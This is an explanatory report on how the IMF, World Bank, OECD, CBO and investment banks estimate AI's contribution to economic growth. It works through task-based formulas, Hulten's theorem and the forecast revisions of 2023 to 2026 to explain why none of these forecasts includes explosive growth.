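# Why bank, central bank and IMF forecasts of AI leave out explosive growth

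## What is explosive growth, and which forecasts leave it out?

Explosive growth is growth of world output above 30% a year, roughly ten times the present pace. The threshold comes from Davidson's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021), a report for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) on whether AI could bring such growth about by 2100. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which prepares economic and budget projections for the US Congress, expects something far smaller from AI. Its projections include an extra 0.1 percentage point a year of productivity growth in the business sector over the coming decade, according to Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026), in *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?*

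CBO's estimate is at the low end of a fairly narrow range. The International Monetary Fund, the World Bank, the OECD, central banks and the large investment banks have also estimated how much AI will add to growth, and most of their estimates fall between 0.1 and 1.5 percentage points a year over about a decade. Many of these institutions also publish an upper scenario, which is the most favourable case they quantify alongside their central forecast. Even in these scenarios, growth nearly always stays within rates that some economy has achieved before.

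The gap matters to people who want to know how near transformative AI is. The term here means AI that can do most of the work people do, with economic effects at least as large as those of the Industrial Revolution. Ajeya Cotra, then a colleague of Davidson's, defined it as AI that drives world output to grow at about 20–30% a year. On her definition, a well-founded forecast of 3% growth until 2100 would rule out transformative AI this century, and Davidson wrote his report partly to see whether economics justified such a forecast. He concluded that it did not, but he did not predict explosive growth either. He put the chance of sufficiently advanced AI arriving this century above 30%, and the chance that explosive growth would follow above one in three, which gave him an overall probability of more than 10%.

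### What the growth figures measure

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the value of what an economy produces in a year. Economists usually quote real GDP, which excludes the effect of changing prices, and often divide it by population to get GDP per head. Potential growth is the rate an economy can sustain without rising inflation. CBO's *The Economic Outlook for 2026 to 2036 in 17 Slides* (2026) puts US potential growth at 2.1% a year until 2030 and 1.8% from 2031 to 2036.

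Total factor productivity (TFP) is output per unit of labour and capital combined. CBO's 0.1 point applies to TFP in the nonfarm business sector, which makes up about three quarters of the US economy. Dynan and colleagues work through a case in which TFP growth in that sector rises by 0.5 points a year. Given the sector's share of the economy, this directly adds about 0.38 points to GDP growth. Higher productivity also makes investment more worthwhile, so firms add capital, and after a decade GDP is about 5% higher than it would have been. CBO's boost is a fifth as large, so it should raise GDP by about 1%. This agrees with CBO's own estimate of AI's effect on output in 2036, which Bove reported in *Trump's immigration curbs will help take 2.4 million people out of the workforce* (2026).

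Percentage points measure the difference between two rates. If growth goes from 1.8% to 1.9%, it has risen by 0.1 percentage point, which is an increase of more than 5% in the rate itself. Of the two figures at the start of this section, CBO's 0.1 percentage point is an addition to growth, while Davidson's 30% is the whole growth rate. The world economy already grows at about 3% a year, so AI would have to add about 27 percentage points to reach Davidson's threshold.

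A level effect raises output once, while a growth effect raises the rate at which output keeps growing. Economists at the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, used the light bulb as an example of a level effect, as Fortune (2025) reported. Productivity grew faster while households and firms were installing bulbs. Once everyone had them, the extra growth faded, leaving output per hour permanently higher but growing no faster than before. The economists contrasted the light bulb with the electric dynamo, which kept prompting further inventions, and the compound microscope, which made research itself more productive. They left open which of these generative AI will resemble.

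Over a single decade the two effects can look identical. Suppose AI raises output by 5% between now and 2036 and adds nothing after that. Growth will be about half a percentage point faster for ten years and then fall back. If AI instead adds half a point to TFP growth permanently, the ten-year result is much the same, but Dynan and colleagues find GDP about 10% higher after two decades and 16% higher after three. Most institutions publish ten-year estimates, which are therefore weak evidence of which effect the forecasters assume. Press accounts can add to the confusion. Anews' *Artificial intelligence could lift GDP between 1% to 45%* (2026), on a report by White House economists, gives 45% first as a rise in the level of GDP and elsewhere as an annual growth rate.

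### Ten years at different rates

Small differences in growth rates compound, but not by much over ten years. The table takes four rates from the debate and adds the long-run American average. CBO's figure is 0.1 points. In *Advances in AI will boost productivity, living standards over time*, a Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas article, Wynne and Derr treat an extra 0.3 points a year for a decade as a reasonable scenario. They took that figure from the bottom of a range by Goldman Sachs economists, whose median estimate is 1.5 points.

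| Rate | Calculation | Result after ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 points a year extra | 1.001 to the power 10 | Output about 1% higher than without AI |
| 0.3 points a year extra | 1.003 to the power 10 | Output about 3% higher than without AI |
| 1.5 points a year extra | 1.015 to the power 10 | Output about 16% higher than without AI |
| 1.9% a year (US GDP per head since 1870) | 1.019 to the power 10 | GDP per head about 21% above its starting point |
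| 30% a year (explosive growth) | 1.3 to the power 10 | Output almost 14 times its starting point |

The world economy doubles every 20 to 30 years at 3% annual growth, but would double every two to three years at 30%, as Davidson (2021) points out in *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth*.

The American growth rate is a useful benchmark because it has changed so little. GDP per head in the United States has grown by about 1.9% a year since 1870, and Wynne and Derr note that this trend continued through two world wars, the Great Depression, electrification, the internal combustion engine and the computer. At that rate, income per head grows about eighteenfold between 1870 and 2024. An economy growing at 30% a year would multiply its output eighteenfold in eleven years.

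Their chart also shows that the middling estimates imply little change. An extra 0.3 points of growth a year for a decade would leave GDP per head in 2050 only a few thousand dollars above the old trend. Goldman's median, however, would add 1.5 points to 1.9%, nearly doubling the American growth rate. The United States would still grow at about a third of the pace of China's fastest catch-up years, when growth never held above 10% for long, and that pace is a third of Davidson's threshold.

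### Five kinds of document

Claims about what "the Fed" or "the IMF" expects from AI often rest on documents of very different standing.

An official baseline is the forecast that an institution publishes as its central case. CBO's February outlook (CBO, 2026) covers the current year and the next ten, and shows what the budget and the economy would look like if tax and spending laws generally stayed the same. It treats AI as one of several influences on the economy, with wider adoption raising productivity while an ageing population slows the growth of the workforce. CBO aims for the middle of the range of likely outcomes, according to its January 2026 economic report. Administrations also publish baselines, which are usually more optimistic. The White House's *The Year in Review and the Years Ahead* (2026) projects real GDP growth of 3.0% a year over the eleven-year budget window, while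 CBO expects an average of 1.8% from 2027 to 2036. Growth of 3.0% a year would raise output by about a third in ten years.

In a published scenario, an institution works out what would follow if some assumption changed, without claiming that it will. The institution chooses scenarios based on what it wants to test. CBO's *How Changes in Economic Conditions Might Affect the Federal Budget* (2026) contains four, each of which would increase the deficit by between $166 billion and $379 billion over ten years. The baseline deficit for the same period is $24.4 trillion, so even the most severe scenario raises it by less than 2%. Scenarios of this sort measure how sensitive a budget is to ordinary economic disappointments and aren't meant to cover everything that might happen.

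A staff paper is research that an institution's employees publish under their own names. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), in the Federal Reserve Board's discussion series, finds that AI's effects on aggregate productivity growth appear small so far and that the recent pickup probably has older causes. According to its cover note, the analysis and conclusions are the authors' own and "do not indicate concurrence" by other research staff or the Board of Governors.

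Speeches by governors and chief economists have more authority than staff papers and often range more widely. They express the speaker's judgement, which may show where an institution's thinking is heading but doesn't change any published number until the next forecast round.

Many of the larger figures in circulation come from research notes that investment banks send to their clients, and the assumptions in these notes need close reading. Goldman's range, for example, is 0.3 to 3.0 points a year, but Wynne and Derr say it applies to the decade after widespread adoption of AI. Reading it as a forecast for the next ten calendar years adds an assumption about how fast firms will adopt the technology.

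The disclaimer on a staff paper matters because the paper has not gone through the process that produces a central bank's forecast. That forecast combines the work of many people, has to be consistent with the bank's forecasts for inflation, employment and interest rates, and feeds into decisions for which the bank answers in public. A staff paper's authors may have included a sentence because it was interesting, or because a referee asked for it. For example, Wynne and Derr's chart has one line on which machines learn to produce everything and living standards shoot upward, and another on which AI brings about human extinction. A Federal Reserve Bank published both, but the article carries the usual notice that its views should not be attributed to the Dallas Fed or the Federal Reserve System, and Wynne and Derr see little evidence for giving either line much weight. The notice also applies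 to their 0.3 points, which are not a Federal Reserve forecast.

Sweeping claims without numbers also need careful reading, even when they come from the institution itself. In its first report on AI, CBO wrote that the technology could transform society as the steam engine and electrification once did. The House Budget Committee, which commissioned the report, highlighted that passage. The comparison is compatible with the figure of 0.1 points a year, because electrification did not lastingly change the growth rate of American income per head.

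### Modest baselines, modest upper scenarios

There are two things to explain, and an answer to one need not answer the other.

The baselines are modest partly because of what a baseline is for. If CBO's economists thought there was a one-in-ten chance of explosive growth by 2036, a projection aimed at the middle of the likely outcomes would hardly move. The chance might not show up in the uncertainty bands around CBO's projections either, because they cover only about two thirds of the probability. In CBO's slides, the band for average growth from the end of 2024 to the end of 2036 runs from 2.7% to 5.1% a year, including inflation. An explosion would lie in the remaining third of the probability, for which the slides give no figures. Most institutions also get their central number from a task-based estimate, which multiplies the share of economic tasks that AI affects by the average cost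 saving on them, so the result can be no larger than those two inputs allow.

The other question is why the upper scenarios are modest too. A scenario need not be likely, so an institution could publish one with 30% growth and give it a probability of 1%, but hardly any has. Economists who write under their own names also tend to leave such scenarios out. Dynan and colleagues describe four scenarios and decline to assign them probabilities. In the boldest, AI raises unemployment and all the income gains go to owners of capital. Productivity in that scenario grows 1 percentage point a year faster than CBO projects, which would make GDP about 10% higher after a decade. They list possibilities they left aside, namely that AI might have only small effects, that it might help lower-paid workers most, or that people might take their gains as leisure, but they don't list growth faster than in their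 boldest scenario.

The choice of method and the expectation of a bottleneck are more plausible explanations for why forecasts leave out explosive growth than lack of imagination, though that is possible too. Models that produce explosive growth rely on a feedback loop, and Davidson describes more than one. In some models capital, in the form of AI systems, substitutes so well for human labour that accumulation alone can drive the acceleration: more capital yields more output, which pays for more capital. In others the loop runs through automated research, in which AI systems do the work of researchers, including research on AI itself, and through an idea production function, the equation for how research effort turns into new technology. A task-based estimate contains neither loop. An economist may also have considered automated research and still expect a bottleneck, a task or input that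 AI does not speed up and that limits total output however fast everything else improves. Outsiders cannot tell whether a forecaster considered explosive growth and rejected it or used a method that could never have produced it.

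## How does a standard estimate turn AI into a few percent of GDP?

Many estimates of what AI will add to growth go back to one short formula in Acemoglu's *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (2025). Daron Acemoglu, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, first circulated the paper in April 2024, and economists at the OECD and elsewhere have since put their own numbers into it. It is a task-based estimate, and its result is the gain in TFP over ten years. The share of GDP that AI affects and the average cost saving are each products themselves, so the calculation needs four inputs:

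TFP gain over ten years = exposed share × share worth automating × saving on labour cost × labour share

### The four inputs

The exposed share is the part of GDP that comes from tasks AI could take over or speed up. Researchers usually estimate it by taking a list of the tasks in each occupation, such as the American O*NET database, and judging whether AI could cut the time each task takes. Acemoglu used 19.9%, a figure from a 2023 study of large language models by Eloundou and colleagues.

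Firms won't use AI for every task it could do. Setting up a system costs money, and if only a few employees do the task for a few hours a week, the wages saved may not cover that cost. The next input is the share of exposed tasks on which AI pays for itself. Acemoglu puts it at 23%, based on Svanberg and colleagues, who worked out in 2024 what computer vision (software that interprets images) would cost American firms and what it would save them. Multiplying 19.9% by 23% leaves about 4.6% of GDP.

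Acemoglu estimated the saving on labour costs by averaging the results of two experiments. Customer-service staff became 14% more productive in their first month with an AI assistant, and professionals using ChatGPT became about 40% more productive, which gives an average of 27%. Tasks also require buildings, machines and other capital, which AI does not make cheaper in this calculation. Acemoglu put labour's share of the cost of exposed tasks at 57%, so a 27% saving on labour reduces the total cost of those tasks by 15.4%.

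The product is 0.199 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.57 = 0.0070, or 0.7% more TFP after ten years. That is about 0.07 percentage points a year, the figure that the World Bank's *How much will AI affect global growth?* (2026) gives for Acemoglu. Marginal Revolution's blog post *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) warned readers of the first draft that its 0.71% was the total for the decade, not an annual rate, and added that 0.71 points a year would have been a plausible estimate. Acemoglu thought even 0.7% over ten years might be too high, because the experiments covered tasks that are easy for AI to learn. Allowing for harder tasks, he lowered the ten-year total to less than 0.55%.

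GDP rises by more than TFP once firms have added capital. If capital earns a third of national income, as the World Bank assumes when it converts between the two measures, output per worker eventually rises 1.5 times as much as TFP. Acemoglu's 0.7% TFP gain would then raise GDP by about 1%.

### Hulten's theorem

The licence for all this multiplying is a result that the economist Charles Hulten published in 1978. Hulten's theorem says that a small cost saving in one activity raises TFP by that saving times the activity's share of output. Suppose bookkeeping makes up 2% of output and new software makes it 10% cheaper. TFP then rises by 0.2%. For many activities at once, economists add up the contributions:

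percentage change in TFP ≈ sum over all activities of (share of output × percentage cost saving)

Cheaper bookkeeping frees people and equipment worth 0.2% of output for other uses. Firms will also reorganise around the cheaper service, and customers will buy more of it. When the saving is small, these adjustments add almost nothing to output, because moving a few resources between uses makes hardly any difference in an economy that already uses its resources well. An economist can therefore estimate the gain from each activity's share of the economy and the saving on it, and ignore most of the economy's structure.

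The theorem requires that prices reflect what resources are worth, which is only roughly true anywhere, and that the change be small. When an activity becomes much cheaper, its share of output changes too, and the adjustments no longer cancel out. Acemoglu's estimated saving of 15.4% on 4.6% of the economy is small enough that this does not matter.

### Changing one input at a time

Acemoglu's formula multiplies its inputs, so moderate disagreements about each one produce a large disagreement about the total. Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, kept the formula but reassessed the evidence for each input. Their central estimate is 0.68 percentage points a year, nearly ten times his. The table starts from Acemoglu's inputs and replaces one at a time with theirs.

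| Input changed | Calculation | TFP gain over ten years | Points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (Acemoglu) | 0.199 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.57 | 0.7% | 0.07 |
| Exposed share raised to 60% | 0.60 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.57 | 2.1% | 0.21 |
| Share worth automating raised to 50% | 0.199 × 0.50 × 0.27 × 0.57 | 1.5% | 0.15 |
| Saving on labour cost raised to 40% | 0.199 × 0.23 × 0.40 × 0.57 | 1.0% | 0.10 |
| All three (Aghion and Bunel) | 0.60 × 0.50 × 0.40 × 0.57 | 6.8% | 0.68 |

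Two of the changes are easy to defend. Acemoglu's 23% holds only at the computing costs of the time, and those costs are falling. Svanberg and colleagues calculated that if they fell by 22% a year, a rate that another study had measured for computing, AI would pay for itself on about half of exposed tasks within ten years. If they fell by 50% a year, the share would be about 80%. For the labour saving, Aghion and Bunel added an experiment in which programmers gained 55.8%, which Acemoglu had left out because the task was so narrowly defined. They also used the customer-service gain after several months, about 25%, instead of the 14% of the first month.

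The exposed share matters most, since it triples the result, and Aghion and Bunel's choice is shakier here. Their 60% comes from a study of exposure in the United States by economists at the International Monetary Fund (IMF). Aghion and Bunel treat it as a share of tasks and assume that the share of GDP is similar. In IMF material, however, 60% is the share of jobs in advanced economies that are exposed to AI, and an exposed job can include plenty of work that AI doesn't touch. Goldman Sachs economists found that about two thirds of American jobs are exposed to some degree, but only a quarter of the work is. Using 25% instead of 60% lowers Aghion and Bunel's estimate from 0.68 to about 0.29 points a year. Their 60% and 50% together also imply that AI improves 30% of all tasks, while the World Bank reports a range of 5% to 15% from American studies.

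Aghion and Bunel show how much depends on such choices. Taking the lowest value in the literature for every input gives 0.07 points a year, and taking the highest gives 1.24. They also made an estimate without the formula, by assuming that AI will raise productivity as much as earlier technologies did. Electricity in Europe in the 1920s suggests an extra 1.3 points of labour productivity growth a year, and computers in the United States around 2000 suggest 0.8. This check depends on how well the analogy holds, but the lower figure is not far from their central estimate.

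### The Goldman Sachs estimate

The best-known high estimate is older than Acemoglu's paper and does not use his formula. In March 2023 Hatzius, Briggs and colleagues at Goldman Sachs published *The Potentially Large Effects of Artificial Intelligence on Economic Growth*, usually cited as Briggs and Kodnani. They started from O*NET, a database that describes more than 900 occupations, and judged that generative AI could do 13 of its 39 kinds of work activity, such as getting information, analysing data and scheduling. O*NET also rates the difficulty of tasks from 1 to 7, and they assumed that AI could manage anything up to level 4, such as working out the interest cost of financing a new building. They excluded occupations in which people mostly work outdoors or with their hands. On these assumptions AI could do a quarter of current work in the United States, including 46% in office administration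 but only 6% in construction.

Goldman's economists turned exposure into growth by adding up three effects on labour productivity. In their estimate, about 7% of workers lose their jobs to AI, which saves their labour. Most of them find new work that is slightly less productive. The 63% of workers whose jobs are partly exposed stay in those jobs and become more productive. Together, these effects add 1.5 percentage points a year to productivity growth for a decade, starting when roughly half of businesses use AI.

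This is a gain in output per worker, so it can't be compared directly with Acemoglu's TFP figure. The World Bank's conversion turns it into about 1 point of TFP a year, roughly fourteen times his estimate. In Acemoglu's formula, raising the exposed share from 19.9% to Goldman's 25% lifts the result only to 0.09 points a year. If firms also automate all of that work instead of 23% of it, the result rises to 0.38. To reach a full point, the average saving on labour cost would then have to be about 70% instead of 27%. Goldman and Acemoglu therefore roughly agree on how much work is exposed to AI, but disagree about how much of it firms will automate and how much they will save.

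The estimated productivity gain for workers who keep their jobs rests on weaker evidence than the exposure figure. Hatzius and colleagues based the gain on five studies of firms that had adopted earlier kinds of AI, in which productivity typically grew 2 to 3 percentage points a year faster. They warned that generative AI differs enough from earlier AI to make these results hard to apply to it. Firms that adopt a technology early may also be the ones with the most to gain from it.

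The boost in their scenarios again depends heavily on the inputs. If AI can handle only tasks of difficulty 2, such as skimming a short article for its main point, the boost is 0.3 points a year. If it reaches difficulty 6, such as analysing the cost of medical care in all US hospitals, the boost is 2.9 points. Spreading the same gains over 20 years halves the annual figure. The authors considered all this too uncertain to include in Goldman's baseline, and the bank later forecast a boost of only 0.4 points to US growth by 2034.

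### Industries and countries

Acemoglu's formula treats the economy as a single pool of tasks. Francesco Filippucci and co-authors at the OECD divided it into industries, beginning with *Miracle or Myth?* in 2024. They first apply the same kind of multiplication to each industry, using its own mix of tasks and a forecast of how quickly firms will adopt AI. They then feed the results into a model of the whole economy in which industries buy from one another, so cheaper legal services, for example, also lower costs for the builders and hospitals that use lawyers. *Miracle or Myth?* estimates that AI would add 0.25 to 0.6 percentage points to annual TFP growth.

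Much of the range in these estimates comes from different forecasts of adoption. Filippucci, Gal and colleagues (2025) modelled slow, medium and fast adoption in the G7 countries and found that AI would add 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points to annual labour productivity growth in those that specialise in highly exposed industries. Countries with less of this work gain less, and *Opportunities and Risks of Artificial Intelligence for Productivity* (Filippucci, Gal and colleagues, 2025) puts the gain for some G7 members at only half that of the United States.

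Dividing the economy into industries also lets the OECD economists correct for an effect they would miss if they treated it as a single pool of tasks. AI speeds up some industries much more than others. As the faster industries' products become cheaper, people may spend a growing share of their income on everything else, which would give slow-growing industries more weight in the average growth rate. Economists call this Baumol's growth disease, after William Baumol.

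Suppose, as a made-up example, that knowledge work accounts for 40% of spending and everything else for 60%, and that AI doubles productivity in knowledge work. If people still want the two in the same proportions, the old basket of goods now costs 20 + 60 = 80 instead of 100, and the economy can produce 25% more. Knowledge work is then only a quarter of spending, so a second doubling lowers the cost only from 80 to 70 and adds 14% to output. If people instead buy so much more knowledge work that its share of spending stays at 40%, each doubling adds about 32%.

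The size of the correction depends on which of these cases is closer to the truth. Filippucci, Gal and Schief (2026), in *Aggregate Productivity Gains from Artificial Intelligence*, applied the method to 65 American industries and found that AI could add up to 0.9 percentage points to annual TFP growth, mostly in knowledge-intensive services. The Baumol effect remained small as long as buyers were willing enough to switch to the cheaper products, or workers and capital could move freely between industries. This result applies to gains of that size. In the example above, the drag grows with every doubling, so the correction could be large for a very large gain even if it is small for a modest one.

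*The Global Impact of AI: Mind the Gap* (2025), by Eugenio Cerutti and other IMF economists, models AI's effect on GDP in several groups of countries, from advanced economies to low-income ones. It runs the model once with high and once with low TFP growth from AI, and measures how far each group's real GDP after ten years departs from its path without AI. Spilimbergo, a deputy director of the IMF's research department, shows the results of both runs side by side in the presentation *AI* (2025). The size of the TFP gain is an assumption, and the model estimates how its effects differ across the world. The World Bank counts the paper among the few studies to cover poorer countries, which generally find much smaller benefits there.

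The basic formula gives smaller gains for low-income countries because fewer of their jobs are exposed to AI. About 60% of jobs are exposed in advanced economies but only 26% in low-income countries, according to IMF figures that the World Bank cites. With every other input equal, a low-income country would gain less than half as much. The other inputs are unlikely to be equal, since firms there have less access to the computers, skills and reliable internet connections that AI requires.

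### What the formula settles in advance

A forecaster who uses this method makes several assumptions before looking up any number, including how good AI will become. The exposure ratings and productivity experiments describe the systems of 2022 and 2023, and Acemoglu applied them to the following decade. Aghion and Bunel assumed that AI would become cheaper but not more capable. Goldman's difficulty levels come closest to a forecast of better AI, but its strongest office-work scenario stops at level 6 of 7. The bank also considered combining AI with robots, but this raised the exposed share of work only to 35%.

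Newer evidence could change the inputs considerably. *The AI Productivity Gap* (Adhikari, 2026) compares Acemoglu's estimate with one based on how people use Claude, Anthropic's AI system. Both assume that AI affects work earning 18–20% of total wages. People worked 1.2 to 1.6 times as fast with AI in the laboratory experiments behind Acemoglu's estimate, while the usage data suggest 9 to 12 times. The estimates of annual growth differ by a factor of about 16, at roughly 0.06 percentage points for Acemoglu's and 0.7–1.2 for the one based on usage. The usage data probably overstate the gain, since people tend to use AI for the tasks on which it helps most. Speed also can't explain the whole gap within Acemoglu's formula, because someone who works ten times as fast saves 90% of the time, which is only 3.3 times the 27% saving he assumes. The estimates must differ in some other way too, perhaps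 in how much of the exposed work they assume people do with AI.

The formula also treats every gain as a level effect, meaning that AI raises output but adds no further growth once firms have automated the tasks worth automating. Aghion and Bunel say the faster growth they estimate is transitory, and the World Bank notes that most American studies assume a one-time boost over about a decade. The decade is a separate assumption about how quickly firms adopt AI, and the formula would give the same total for five years or thirty.

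Standard estimates also leave out automated research, which is why Aghion and Bunel call theirs a possible lower bound. The LessWrong essay *Contra Acemoglu on AI* complains more sharply that Acemoglu claims to assess AI's effect on the whole economy but dismisses its most important channels in a sentence. This is a fair criticism of the paper's title but much less fair of its arithmetic, which is a reasonable way to estimate what AI will save on existing tasks.

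The method takes today's industries as given, so it misses gains from new ones, as Spilimbergo, a senior official at an institution that publishes such estimates, pointed out. Most of the gains from electricity and the internal combustion engine came from industries that did not exist beforehand, and nobody can rate tasks for exposure in an industry that doesn't exist yet. He thought this left current estimates widely dispersed and unreliable.

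### If AI could do nearly everything

Suppose every task in the economy is exposed to AI and worth automating. The exposed share and the share worth automating both become 1, and the formula reduces to the saving on labour cost times the labour share. With Acemoglu's 27% saving, TFP rises by 15.4% over the decade, or about 1.4% a year. The ten-year gain is 22 times his estimate and would be a historic boom.

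Raising the saving on each task increases the estimate less, because the saving can't exceed 100%. Going from 27% to 100% multiplies the estimate by 3.7. In *Global Economic and Financial Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, an IMF note on a workshop about advanced AI, Barhoumi, de Carvalho and colleagues (2026) likewise conclude that the share of tasks automated probably matters more for growth than the gain within each task.

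If AI did all human work at no cost, the formula would give a gain of 57%, which is the labour share. No choice of inputs can produce a larger gain, whereas ten years of explosive growth would multiply output almost fourteenfold. The formula could produce growth above 30% only if the whole 57% came in a single year, and growth would fall back the year after.

Hulten's theorem is accurate only for small changes, though, and it stops giving the right answer long before that point. Halving the cost of everything lets the same resources produce twice as much, a gain of 100%, but the formula gives 50%. The table shows the difference when all tasks are exposed. Its third column divides by the remaining cost, on the assumption that the capital needed for each task stays the same.

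| Saving on labour cost | TFP gain from the formula | TFP gain worked out in full | Annual rate of the full gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27% | 15% | 18% | 1.7% |
| 40% | 23% | 30% | 2.6% |
| 90% | 51% | 105% | 7.5% |
| 100% | 57% | 133% | 8.8% |

The formula becomes less accurate gradually as the gain grows. For Aghion and Bunel's 6.8% estimate, the error is about half a percentage point over ten years, which is negligible compared with the uncertainty in their inputs. With all tasks exposed, the formula understates the gain by about a sixth if the cost saving is 27%, and by half if it is 90%. An economist can also overstate the gain by entering the increase in productivity instead of the cost saving. In the knowledge-work example, doubling productivity is a 100% increase, and 40% of that gives an estimated gain of 40%, but the economy gained only 25% when people wanted fixed proportions.

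Even the full calculation stays far below explosive growth because 43% of costs go to capital. The calculation holds the amount of capital per task fixed, so once labour costs nothing, machines and buildings limit output. If AI could build more of those too, growth would depend on how fast capital accumulated, which the task-based formula leaves out.

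## How did the estimates of the IMF, the World Bank, the OECD and budget offices change from 2023 to 2026?

Between 2023 and 2026, AI changed official growth forecasts mainly through spending on chips and data centres. The IMF raised its forecasts for the next year or two because companies were increasing this spending faster than it had expected. Its medium-term forecasts, which depend on how productive economies will be once the data centres are built, hardly changed. CBO included a productivity gain from AI in its central forecast, but only 0.1 percentage points a year.

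In its April 2023 *World Economic Outlook*, published a few months after the release of ChatGPT, the IMF forecast global growth of 3.0% in 2028. In April 2024, it forecast 3.1% for 2029. In April 2026, the IMF (2026) projected average growth of 3.1% for 2028 to 2031, which it called lacklustre compared with the average of 3.7% from 2000 to 2019.

### Estimates of what AI adds

The IMF's first long study of AI, a staff note of January 2024 on AI and work, is best known for its estimate that about 40% of jobs worldwide are exposed to AI. Kristalina Georgieva, the IMF's managing director, was still using that figure in October 2026, according to The Korea Times' *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (2026). Exposure is only one input to a growth estimate, so the figure could stay the same while the estimates built on it changed.

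The table lists the growth figures that followed. The IMF's range for January 2026 comes from MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *IMF Sees AI Lifting Growth but Warns of Correction Risk*. The OECD papers are the three in which Filippucci and co-authors applied the task-based method industry by industry.

| Date | Institution and document | Period | What AI adds | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
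| April 2024 | IMF, *World Economic Outlook* | Medium term | Up to 0.8 points of world growth | Separate analysis |
| 2024 | OECD economists, *Miracle or Myth?* | About ten years | 0.25 to 0.6 points a year of TFP growth | Research paper |
| December 2024 | CBO, first report on AI | Open | No growth figure | Discussion |
| 2025 | OECD economists, study of the G7 | About ten years | 0.4 to 1.3 points a year of labour productivity growth in the most exposed economies | Research paper |
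| January 2026 | IMF, *Outlook* update | 2026, then medium term | Up to 0.3 points in 2026, then 0.1 to 0.8 points a year | Upper scenario |
| February 2026 | CBO, budget and economic outlook | 2026 to 2036 | 0.1 points a year of productivity growth | Baseline |
| April 2026 | IMF, *World Economic Outlook* | Near term, then medium term | Up to 0.3 points, then 0.1 to 0.8 points | Upside risk, outside the baseline |
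| 2026 | OECD economists, study of 65 US industries | About ten years | Up to 0.9 points a year of TFP growth | Research paper |

Only CBO's figure is part of a baseline. Several figures in the last section came from the World Bank's review of other economists' estimates. The Bank published its own scenarios in June 2026, which this report covers later with the other upper scenarios.

The OECD estimates rose less than they appear to, because some measure TFP and others measure labour productivity. Using the World Bank's conversion factor of 1.5, the 2024 range of 0.25 to 0.6 points of TFP equals about 0.4 to 0.9 points of labour productivity, compared with 0.4 to 1.3 points in 2025. The top of the range rose by nearly half, while the bottom stayed the same. The 2026 paper's maximum of 0.9 points of TFP converts to about 1.35 points of labour productivity, barely above the 2025 maximum.

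Some of the increase between 2024 and 2025 may come from modelling choices. The 2025 study covered several countries and included a case in which firms adopt AI quickly, so the same total gain occurs over fewer years. All three are research papers, so a higher number in one does not mean that the OECD raised its growth forecasts.

### AI as spending

A new data centre adds to GDP while it is being built, even if it is never put to good use. GDP is the sum of consumption, investment, government purchases and exports, minus imports, which are subtracted because they were produced abroad. Suppose an American company spends $100 billion on data centres, including $60 billion on imported chips and servers. American investment rises by $100 billion and imports rise by $60 billion, so American GDP rises by $40 billion. Most of the other $60 billion counts towards the GDP of the countries that made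 the equipment.

The IMF estimates that investment in AI added about 0.5 percentage points to American growth in 2025, nearly a quarter of the year's 2.1%. The estimate leaves out any productivity gain at the businesses that use AI. Other countries gained too. Mint's *IMF raises India's growth forecast for FY27 and FY28* gives the IMF's 2026 growth forecast for Taiwan as 10.7%, a rate that rich economies almost never reach. Taiwan and South Korea supply almost two thirds of the additional trade in computing hardware, according to Business Standard's *Global economy nears limits of resilience as energy squeeze persists*. Taiwan's growth rate, the most striking one linked to AI in an official forecast, therefore comes largely from selling the equipment.

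The IMF at first expected little from this spending. Its *World Economic Outlook, October 2025* (2025) forecast that growth would slow to 3.1% in 2026, and Axios' *The global economy is still on a path to slower growth* (2025) reported that the IMF doubted the AI boom could soon make up for the damage from tariffs. Three months later the IMF raised the forecast to 3.3%. A blog post on the change, *Global Economy Shakes Off Tariff Shock Amid Tech-Driven Boom* (Adrian and Gourinchas, 2026), attributed it partly to the surge in technology investment, which had reached its highest share of American output since 2001. It also credited easing trade tensions, government spending and easy borrowing conditions.

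The war with Iran then closed the Strait of Hormuz and raised oil and gas prices. The table shows how the IMF's forecasts for world growth changed.

| Edition | Growth in 2026 | Growth in 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 3.1% | 3.2% |
| January 2026 | 3.3% | 3.2% |
| April 2026, without the war | 3.4% | 3.2% |
| April 2026, as published | 3.1% | 3.2% |
| July 2026 | 3.0% | 3.4% |
| October 2026 | 3.1% | 3.4% |

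The IMF's forecast for world growth in 2026 was the same in October 2026 as a year earlier, despite a war and an investment boom in between. The IMF's *World Economic Outlook Update, July 2026* (2026) described the war as a headwind and the boom as a tailwind. Petya Koeva Brooks, the deputy director of its research department, told reporters in July that the surprise since April had been the strength of AI investment, as quoted in Axios' *AI is creating economic winners, says IMF* (2026). The Straits Times' *IMF says AI investment propping up global growth* attributes October's small upgrade largely to strong AI investment as well. Georgieva called investment in AI infrastructure a key factor in keeping world growth near 3%, according to KBC's *IMF raises 2026 global growth forecast to 3.1%*.

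None of this automatically carries over into the medium term, because investment adds to growth only while it is rising. If AI spending rises from 1% of GDP to 2% in one year, all of it on domestic goods, it adds a percentage point to growth. If spending then stays at 2% of GDP, it adds almost nothing to the next year's growth, and if it falls back to 1%, it takes a point away. The Korea Times reports that the IMF's October forecasts assume the boom in AI demand will moderate. That assumption need not reflect doubt about the technology, since spending cannot grow much faster than the economy indefinitely.

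### AI as productivity

After the building phase, AI can keep raising growth only if the people and firms that use it produce more. In April 2026 the IMF said that its baseline, which it called a reference forecast because of the war, did not include AI's direct effects on productivity. It explained that adoption was still modest in many sectors.

The IMF's 3.1% forecast for 2028 to 2031 leaves out AI's direct effect, so it doesn't show that the IMF expects the effect to be small. CBO's economists chose a number for the effect and included it in their baseline. People who cite both forecasts as evidence that official economists expect little from AI are mistaking the IMF's omission for a low estimate.

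The IMF itself estimates that AI could add 0.1 to 0.8 percentage points a year to world growth. Added to the baseline, that gives growth of 3.2% to 3.9%. The top figure is only 0.2 points above the average for 2000 to 2019, and four years at that pace would leave world output about 3% above the baseline. The IMF listed the gain as an upside risk that might arrive "sooner", and said it depended on enough electricity, supplies of critical components and help for workers who have to change jobs.

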